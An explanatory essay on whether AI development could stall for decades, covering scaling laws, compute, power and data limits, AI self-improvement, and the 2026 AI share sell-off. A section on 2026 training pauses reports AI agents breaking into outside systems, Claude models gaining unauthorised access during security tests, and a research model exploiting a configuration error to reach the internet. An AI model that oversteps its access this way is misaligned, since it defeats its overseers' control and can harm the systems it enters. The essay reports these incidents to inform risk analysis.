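# Could AI stall for decades, and what would that mean for long-run AI risk?

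## What a decades-long stall in AI would be

In a decades-long stall in artificial intelligence (AI), the methods behind today's systems stop yielding large improvements, investors and researchers move to another technology, and the most powerful AI arrives decades later than many people now expect. A stall means an unplanned period of ten years or more in which the best systems improve far more slowly than they did between 2020 and 2026. People who worry about advanced AI are interested in this scenario because such a long delay would change when the dangers arrive, and possibly how large they are.

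No stall was visible by the end of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Yet shares in the average company with a purely AI business were down 53%, according to an opinion column, NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026). David Cahn's *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) described both a crashing market and rapidly improving technology. Cahn invests in young companies and may lean towards optimism, but even without his account, a bad year for AI shares is weak evidence about what AI systems can do.

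### The technology and its risks

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which training sets automatically. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a computer program, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the numbers further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can also connect the model to tools so that it can run code or browse the internet over many steps. A model used this way is called an agent.

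Developers have improved these models largely through scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money with broadly the same methods. Researchers measure computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so researchers also use the term effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a developer has ten times the compute and its algorithms need only a quarter as many operations, it has forty times the effective compute.

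Large language models are the current paradigm, the basic technical approach that a generation of AI systems shares. People disagree about whether this paradigm can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, though, so a forecast date for it means little without the forecaster's own definition.

Writers on the long-run risks of such systems worry mainly about three things. The first is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The second is misuse, where the system obeys a user who wants to cause harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists both among the serious risks of AI and gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples of misuse.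 The third is concentration of power. A ruler today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but a government or company with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development does not carry a set probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards around it, he argued, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it and how well they can see what goes on inside it. If he is right, the effect of a long delay depends on what people do with the extra years.

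### The chain of five links

The scenario is a sequence of events, each of which makes the next more likely:

1. **Gains from scaling shrink.** Developers keep multiplying the compute behind their models, and each multiplication buys less improvement.
2. **Returns disappoint investors.** The revenue that was supposed to pay for the data centres and chips does not come.
3. **Money and researchers move to another technology.** Some rival field offers better prospects, and AI has trouble raising funds and hiring.
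4. **The lull lasts for decades.** Too few people with too little money are left to find a way past the obstacle.
5. **Work resumes under new conditions.** Computers are much cheaper by then, and the leading companies, countries and methods may all be different.

Several writers have discussed parts of this question. Erich Grunewald's *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023) is mostly about whether AI systems will meet the expectations of the people paying for them. Anton Leicht's *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024) considers how a lull might begin and how it would affect policy. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people concerned about AI risk, asked whether AI safety researchers were ready for another winter, and whether a winter would do more than move AGI from 2030 to 2040. Grunewald thought a winter would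 be "vastly better than some of the alternatives" because he considered humanity unprepared for very powerful AI, but Leicht thought plateaus were a dangerous time for safety policy.

None of the three discusses investment moving from AI to a rival technology. Leicht discusses a change of technical approach, but he means researchers dropping language models for another kind of AI. There seems to be little published work on a move out of AI altogether, for example into biotechnology or energy.

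Each step towards a stall could fail on its own. Scaling may keep improving models. Even if it stops doing so, investors may still profit, since a model that never improves can save its users labour and becomes cheaper to run as hardware improves. Grunewald expected products like ChatGPT to become profitable without a leap to more powerful AI.

Investors may also lose heavily on one kind of AI and move their remaining money to another. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), covers some fifteen waves of enthusiasm since 1956. Funding for software that automates office work fell 86% in two years, and funding for computer vision fell 67%. Total private investment in AI never halved for long, because the money moved to other kinds of AI. This is evidence against the claim that disappointed investors leave AI altogether,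 although all of those waves were far smaller than the present one.

A lull may also be short. Leicht expects any plateau to be temporary because, as long as compute keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving, AI will eventually become profitable enough to attract investment again. Work may then resume at the same companies with the same methods, in which case the lull would have changed little besides the timing.

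A chain like this is less likely than any of its parts. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance of all five holding is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But a stall does not need the whole chain. If scaling stopped working and nobody found a replacement for fifteen years, that would be a stall even if investors kept spending. The move to a rival technology could turn a lull of a few years into one of decades, because the people who know how to build these systems would be busy with something else. Funding could also dry up for reasons that have little to do with scaling. Grunewald mentions restrictive laws, spectacular accidents, conflict between great powers and extreme economic downturns.

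### Four meanings of "AI winter"

AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in the 1980s, after "nuclear winter", to describe a steep fall in funding and interest when AI failed to meet expectations. The two periods usually called AI winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, lasted about six years each, too short to count as a decades-long stall. People now use the phrase for at least four different things.

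The most technical of these is a capability plateau, where the abilities of the best systems level off under the current method, whatever investors do. Expert systems, for example, were 1980s programs that applied hand-written rules. They had some practical success and then failed to scale.

A loss of public attention is different again, and self-driving cars are a good example. The study in 虎嗅网 found that companies had kept six of 95 dated promises about the cars. Grunewald thought in 2023 that public interest had clearly declined but that investment seemed to have hardly fallen, though he admitted his data on investment were poor. Self-driving companies raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade.

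Investment can also fall while models keep improving, as happened in 2026. Worldwide funding for AI ventures dropped 54% in half a year, from $226.0 billion in the first quarter to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, according to market figures that the Taiwanese reporter 方 (2026) cited from foreign media in *全球AI融資連兩季縮水 市場憂重演千禧年網路泡沫*.

Whether such a drop amounts to a winter depends on the definition, and Grunewald's is the clearest. He held that a winter requires both less excitement and a fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment. The figures for 2026 do not meet this test as they stand, because they compare quarters, and a year's total can rise while its quarters fall. They also leave out most of the money. Four companies that build and rent out data centres, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, still expected to spend more than $1.04 trillion on long-lived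 assets in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?*. Whether a year counts as a winter could therefore depend on whether data centre spending is included along with venture funding.

Grunewald later conceded to a reader that his test was "pretty inclusive (maybe too much so)". He could imagine investment halving and transformative AI still arriving within five years, or the period not looking much like a winter. He had picked an easy threshold on purpose, because he was arguing against William Eden, who had predicted a winter, and wanted to show that one was unlikely even on a generous definition.

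His own figures support the worry. Corporate investment in AI fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, one percentage point short of the threshold, and hardly anyone remembers 2015 as an AI winter. Another reader brought up the dot-com crash, which probably meets the test even though internet use kept growing every year. The test would also miss a stall in which spending stayed flat for twenty years while the models barely improved, because investment would never halve. The 50% threshold is therefore a reasonable sign of trouble in AI finance but a poor measure of a stall, since it doesn't measure what the systems can do or how long the slump lasts.

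### The training pauses of 2026

The fourth meaning of "winter" is a deliberate pause, a slowdown that developers or governments choose for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both made short, partial pauses of this kind in 2026.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as critical. In response, it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, required roughly 20% as much computing power as the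 monitored models themselves used.

Anthropic had similar trouble when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, as the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and then restarted most of them, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). These were small cases of loss of control, but people could still step in.

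OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found.

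Anthropic's next pause was a precaution: on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A ten-year stall would last nearly ninety times as long as a six-week delay.

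Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, pointed out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one. But it conceded that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic mentioned it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A deliberate slowdown could also reduce investment. After Amodei called in September for slower development, AI and chip shares fell worldwide, though chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

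Some people want a deliberate pause closer in length to a stall. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Even if such a pause lasted as long as a stall, it would differ because developers in a pause have a next step they could take and are holding back from it. That gives them an obvious reason to spend the time on safety. In a stall, developers do not know the next step, and many will have gone to work on something else.

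## How progress from scaling could level off

Scaling has always had diminishing returns, but models have kept improving because developers have used several times more compute each year. Progress could level off if developers can't sustain that growth, or if the abilities gained from extra compute are too narrow to lead to AGI.

### What ten times the compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the classic measurement of these returns in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen, using a score called the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right piece a probability of about 14%, and a model with a loss of 1 gives it about 37%.

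For models that made the best use of their compute C, the loss L followed a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A loss of 2 would fall to 1.78, and the model would typically give the right piece a probability of 17% instead of 14%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰, because 1/0.05 is 20).

A curve like this never suddenly goes flat. The next tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11% as the last one, but takes ten times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, though they noted that it must come before the loss reaches zero. Later formulas therefore include a floor, L = L∞ + A/C^α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning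 theory text, treats such formulas as local fits because different experiments give different slopes, so it would be rash to extend the 2020 curve by another factor of a million. The basic pattern still holds, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

The main correction to the 2020 work concerned data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models, and expected data needs to grow only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5. A thousandfold increase in compute then requires about 32 times as much text, compared with six or seven times under the older rule.

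### Why loss is a poor guide to ability

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the resources going into AI, estimate that GPT-4's training took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2's. Under the 2020 scaling law, that increase cuts the loss by only 37%. Yet GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk.

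This is partly because errors compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A modest improvement can therefore turn a useless product into a useful one. A model can also look stuck for the same reason, since at 99% per step it would almost never finish a thousand-step task.

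A more direct measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that the score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (6.5 points for each factor of e). For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The estimate may be too high, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms. Still, each tenfold increase has added roughly the same number of points over many orders of magnitude of compute, so how long ability keeps rising on this measure depends on how long compute can keep multiplying.

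Reinforcement learning produced further gains when pretraining appeared to level off. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and leaks from several companies suggested the same, according to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. By then OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to turn its GPT-4o model into o1, which reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, but o1 scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs.

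The talk of a plateau in 2024 was about pretraining, and developers had another input ready to scale. It may have been wrong even about pretraining. Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend in 2026, and 80,000 Hours gives a much larger pretraining run as the leading explanation.

### Money, chips, power and data

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010 and finds no compelling reason for this growth to stop before 2030. By then, the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2025. An earlier Epoch analysis estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would be feasible by 2030. That leaves room for one more jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, after which scaling runs into several limits in close succession.

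In a 2025 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described how cost could limit scaling. The biggest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $5 million, and costs then rose by about two and a half orders of magnitude (a factor of 316) in five years. That puts the biggest run of 2025 at about $1.6 billion, and the same growth over the next five years would put the biggest run of 2030 at $500 billion. Kokotajlo didn't think technology companies could afford that, and he expected progress to taper off if AI had not transformed the economy by then.

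Kokotajlo's figure is probably too high for 2030. It implies that costs grow 3.2x a year, while 80,000 Hours uses 2.5x because part of the growth in compute comes from better chips. At 2.5x, the 2030 run would cost about $150 billion. Epoch's estimate is lower still, at billions of dollars for each model and around $200 billion for the whole cluster of computers, which a developer would use for many jobs. But the disagreement only affects when costs become too high to keep growing. By 2035, one run would cost about $15 trillion at 2.5x a year, or $158 trillion at Kokotajlo's rate, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

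Revenue could pay for some of this. Frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year by late 2026, and their revenue had grown more than threefold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach about $10 trillion in roughly four years. Companies earning that much could afford enormous training runs, though they would already be selling something close to AGI.

Chips may be a harder limit than money. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the world's leading AI chips. For years it could quickly make more of them by using capacity that had gone to phone chips, but AI already takes up about half of its most advanced production. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML may be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. With chips also getting about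 30% better each year, compute would then grow about 1.5x a year.

Developers have also been scaling in ways they can't sustain. According to Epoch AI, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity in 2025. That capacity grows 2.3x a year and training runs grow 4–5x, so one run's share roughly doubles every year. After five doublings it would be 80%. Runs have also been getting longer, but a developer that trains a model for a year has to keep using the algorithms it started with while its competitors release newer models. Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data, said in 2025 that training compute would grow only 2.5–3x a year without longer runs, and that its growth had probably already fallen below 5x.

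Electricity supply limits how far AI can scale. AI chips are on course to use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as much computing by 2030 would take that to 40%. Developers could ease this limit by paying two or three times the usual price for power, since it is a small part of the cost of running AI. But paying more doesn't always get them permission to build data centres. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

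Text could run short as well. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the supply of natural text will run out around 2029. A commenter on the post argued that progress continues at exponentially rising expense while there is fresh data, and truly plateaus only when that data is gone. Developers can partly make up for the shortage by training models on the output of earlier ones. For example, they can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on those. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of text would probably slow progress in law or management more than in mathematics.

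### What happens when spending stops growing

If spending on training stopped growing but did not fall, developers could still buy better chips each year, and researchers would still find better algorithms. Both would raise effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Effective compute grows 15x a year at a recent pace of 5x for compute and 3x for algorithmic efficiency. With flat spending, compute grows only as fast as hardware improves, which is about 1.35x a year on mid-range estimates. Effective compute then grows 1.35 × 3, or about 4x a year. This is far from a stall, since developers would need about two years to make the progress that now takes one.

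The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, but they may not. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Each discovery also tends to take more work than the last. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can keep growing tenfold every four years.

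Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that when compute growth slows, progress slows in proportion. In logarithmic terms, growth of 1.35x a year is about 19% as fast as growth of 5x. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, it drops from 3x a year to 1.23x, and effective compute grows only 1.66x a year.

| Scenario | Compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | ECI points a year | Time to match one year at the recent pace |
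|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 5x | 3x | 15x | 18 | 1 year |
| Chip supply limits growth | 1.5x | 3x | 4.5x | 10 | 1.8 years |
| Flat spending | 1.35x | 3x | 4x | 9 | 1.9 years |
| Flat spending, and algorithms slow in proportion | 1.35x | 1.23x | 1.66x | 3 | 5.4 years |

The ECI column applies the slope of 6.5 points to each growth rate, so it inherits the doubts about that slope.

METR's time horizon helps illustrate the last row. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. It has been doubling about every four months. If progress slowed in proportion to compute, it would double about every 21 months. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year requires seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at the old pace and more than twelve at the new one. Progress would have stalled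 without any cut in spending. Highly reliable AI would be delayed the longest, because models reach any given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress towards it would happen in the slow period.

A key question is therefore how much the gains from better algorithms depend on compute. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved pretraining efficiency by about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. Many of the advances apparently help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is now capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, better algorithms help until A reaches 10. Capability then stays at 100 however much the algorithms improve.

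They also offer a reason to doubt this extreme. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they were working on huge runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of limited compute, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much they would find, because compute kept growing while today's algorithms were developed.

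### The case that language models are the wrong approach

More compute might also produce the wrong abilities. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a few months GPT-3.5 got this right fairly consistently, and GPT-4 later did so easily. His example failed, but text may still leave out a lot of what people know about the physical world. LeCun has since said that AGI is several years away and perhaps not decades, so his doubts about language models are not a forecast that AI will stall.

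In *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast debate, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI still hasn't solved basic problems he described in 2001. One is how a system can reliably apply an abstract rule to cases unlike those it learned from. Language models have become much more useful without a clean solution to this problem. That doesn't refute Marcus, but it suggests that models can improve a lot before the problem stops their progress.

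In a more cautious version of the sceptical case, AI masters mathematics and most programming but not many other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell good work from bad, which many jobs don't provide. For example, it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. Current models also can't learn continually on the job as a new employee does. If coding is half of a software engineer's work and AI makes coding ten times faster, the engineer's total output still only about doubles. On this view, AI would remain a tool, its revenue would stop growing once it had automated the tasks that can be checked quickly, and the money for further scaling would run out. 80,000 Hours, which thinks AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, considers this the best argument against it.

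Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, criticizes reinforcement learning for its cost. He finds that it scales surprisingly badly and that most of its benefit comes from letting models reason productively for longer. A developer pays for training once, but long reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose in steady steps as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal, so here too, each similar gain required multiplying the amount of reasoning.

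Some of the recent speed of progress also came from a one-time shift of training compute toward reinforcement learning, which used a tiny fraction of it in 2024 and a majority by late 2026. Suppose its share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew 4x a year. Reinforcement learning compute would have grown 800-fold, or about 28x a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

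Ord's argument is hard for outsiders to check. Developers often change the base model, the reinforcement learning and the test settings all at once, so comparing two released models doesn't show which change caused the difference between them. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Developers can also train a new model to give quickly the answers that an older one reached slowly, so some of the computation for long reasoning has to be done only once. The catching-up argument seems sounder, since it depends only on the two shares of compute.

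### The record of 2026

None of these limits had produced a plateau by late 2026. Epoch built FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to stay beyond the reach of AI, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated it in September, just over a year after the benchmark's release. In August 2025, 80,000 Hours had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Epoch has since moved on to 50 unsolved research problems, and in September it listed six of them as solved by AI.

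ECI scores also rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues published that comparison in September 2026, so scores rose by at least ten points a year.

METR had trouble measuring the newest models because most of its tasks are too short to test a model with a time horizon above about 16 hours, and it could not write new ones fast enough. The horizon has doubled every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. At 80% reliability, however, the best models managed only tasks of about three hours.

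This is strong evidence that no plateau had begun, but weaker evidence against the sceptics, because the cautious ones already concede progress in mathematics and programming. METR has found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its collection, which counts against the sceptics, but even those tasks are tidier than most jobs. The record is also a poor guide to the years after 2028. Compute was still growing fast when developers trained these models, so people who expect the inputs to run short would have predicted much the same results.

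### Whether AI could do the research itself

The limits on people and chips would matter less if AI could do AI research. More capable models could find better algorithms, which would make the next models more capable still. If this loop were strong enough, progress would speed up without more human researchers or compute.

In 2026, AI companies reported that AI was having large effects on their own work. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. When the company compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. But OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses AI, which may have started from almost nothing.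 Anthropic's fourfold gain is self-reported, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4–2x.

Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, calculated how strong the loop would have to be. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is more than 1:

- **Return to research:** how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
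- **Ability from algorithms:** how much better algorithms raise the ECI. This is the slope of 6.5 again.
- **Research from ability:** how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort. Since the other two multiply to 6.5, this must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They then estimated the third quantity. If AI did not change productivity in February 2025 but quadrupled it 16 ECI points later, each point added about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. They think even this is very likely an overestimate. If AI only doubled productivity, the top of METR's range, each point added about 4%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over the same period.

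A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56, and by the paper's equations such a loop multiplies the effect of any growth in researchers and experimental compute by about 2.3. But if those inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down despite the loop.

The loop seems to be getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. There are also signs that the loop could weaken again. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence.

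AI may also be good at only part of AI research. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI finds a way to make one of them almost free. The total cost would fall by about half, but it could fall little further until AI could improve the other stage too. Progress would come in a spurt and then slow.

80,000 Hours expects the growth of compute and of the research workforce to slow between 2028 and 2032, so AI has only a few years before then to become good enough at research to sustain progress. It could still reach that level later, since models would be gaining a few ECI points a year even in the slowest scenario above. But research also gets harder as it advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this effect in its model of the self-improvement loop as "frontier hardness". AI could end a slowdown by itself only if its research skill grew faster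 than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

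## How money and researchers could leave AI

AI development could also slow for lack of money, even while the technology is still improving. Investors sold AI shares heavily from October 2026, and by late November some companies that build data centres faced very high borrowing costs. But by early December no large company appeared to have cut its spending plans, so there was little sign that the sell-off had slowed AI development.

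### From share prices to training runs

A fall in a company's share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, because new shares sell for less and lenders, seeing a weaker borrower, charge higher interest. The fall doesn't reduce the cash the company already has.

Suppose a data centre firm wants to borrow $10 billion to build a site for an AI developer. Interest would be $800 million a year at 8% and $1.8 billion at 18%. If the developer's rent covers only the lower figure, the firm will postpone the site and won't order the chips for it. A year or two later, the developer will have less compute than it planned. It must divide what it has between paying customers and training, and if it is short of cash, it will probably favour the customers. Some of its researchers may then leave, because they can't get compute for their experiments or because the shares that make up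 part of their pay have lost value.

This mattered less when the hyperscalers, the few very large companies that build and rent out data centres, could pay for them out of profits. But *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, explained that planned investment had grown so large that companies would have to turn from cash flow to debt, and they soon did. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations brought in, and only Microsoft brought in enough to cover its spending.

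Much of this debt depends on a few AI developers being able to pay their bills. *高負債、高槓桿、高周轉* (2026), a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes how the borrowing builds up. A developer signs a contract to pay for computing capacity whether it uses it or not. The company building that capacity borrows against the contract, and can borrow against the chips too once they are installed. Oracle, for example, has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI. In July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to the last grade above junk and called OpenAI a key credit risk. Doubts about one developer can make borrowing more expensive for several builders at once.

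### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Chinese AI shares fell first. The STAR50, an index of leading Chinese technology companies, lost 40%, or about $480 billion, in the four months to late October. According to The Week's *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting*, one worry was that Chinese developers give many of their models away, which has led to fierce price competition. Such competition can ruin investors even if the technology keeps improving, since even an excellent model can earn little if a rival offers something similar for free.

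The Nasdaq, a US share index dominated by technology companies, was nearly 8% below its record by 2 November, according to Reuters' *ECB flags AI valuations, bond stress and fund losses as main risks* (2026). Its worst week came later that month, when it fell 10%, the most since 2020. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026), but its shares still fell 23% that week.

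Some of the causes had little to do with AI's prospects. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Interest rates were high, with ten-year US government bonds yielding nearly 5%. The Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made investors expect tougher rules for AI and data centres.

The specialist data centre firms, or neoclouds, were in the most trouble. On 25 November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. That yield indicates roughly what new borrowing would cost CoreWeave, though it doesn't change the interest the company pays on those bonds. CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September, according to the investor article *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). Replacing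 all of that debt at 18% would cost about $8.5 billion a year in interest. The price of insurance against default also hit records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave.

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers covered 169 managers with $461 billion between them in November. The share holding an above-normal amount of technology stock, minus the share holding a below-normal amount, fell to 12% from 37% in October, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026) reports that 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30% a month earlier.

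These managers were worried, but they had not abandoned AI. The 12% balance means more of them held extra technology shares than held too few, and only 3% expected a recession. But Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that they answered between 6 and 12 November, so the survey missed the worst week.

The European Central Bank (ECB) was more concerned about the debt. In its Financial Stability Review of 18 November, it warned that a boom funded by borrowing could end in overcapacity and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the world economy, according to Τα Νέα's *Έκθεση Ευρωπαϊκής Κεντρικής Τράπεζας* (2026). Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that hyperscalers had issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market during the year. The ECB also estimated that technology giants had more than $4 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets,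 and noted that many of the debts will outlast the chips they paid for. But it did not call AI a bubble, and acknowledged that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far met expectations.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Figures for OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things. In late September, reports put its annualized revenue near $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported about $50 billion. *From Bad To Worse* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of sceptical financial commentary, attributes the gap to partners' gross revenue. The higher figure apparently included money that customers paid to OpenAI's partners and that OpenAI did not keep.

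Annualized revenue also differs from a year's sales. OpenAI calculates it by adding its subscription revenue to a yearly projection of recent usage. A fast-growing company's annualized revenue will be much higher than its sales for the year, and OpenAI expected sales of only about $35 billion in 2026.

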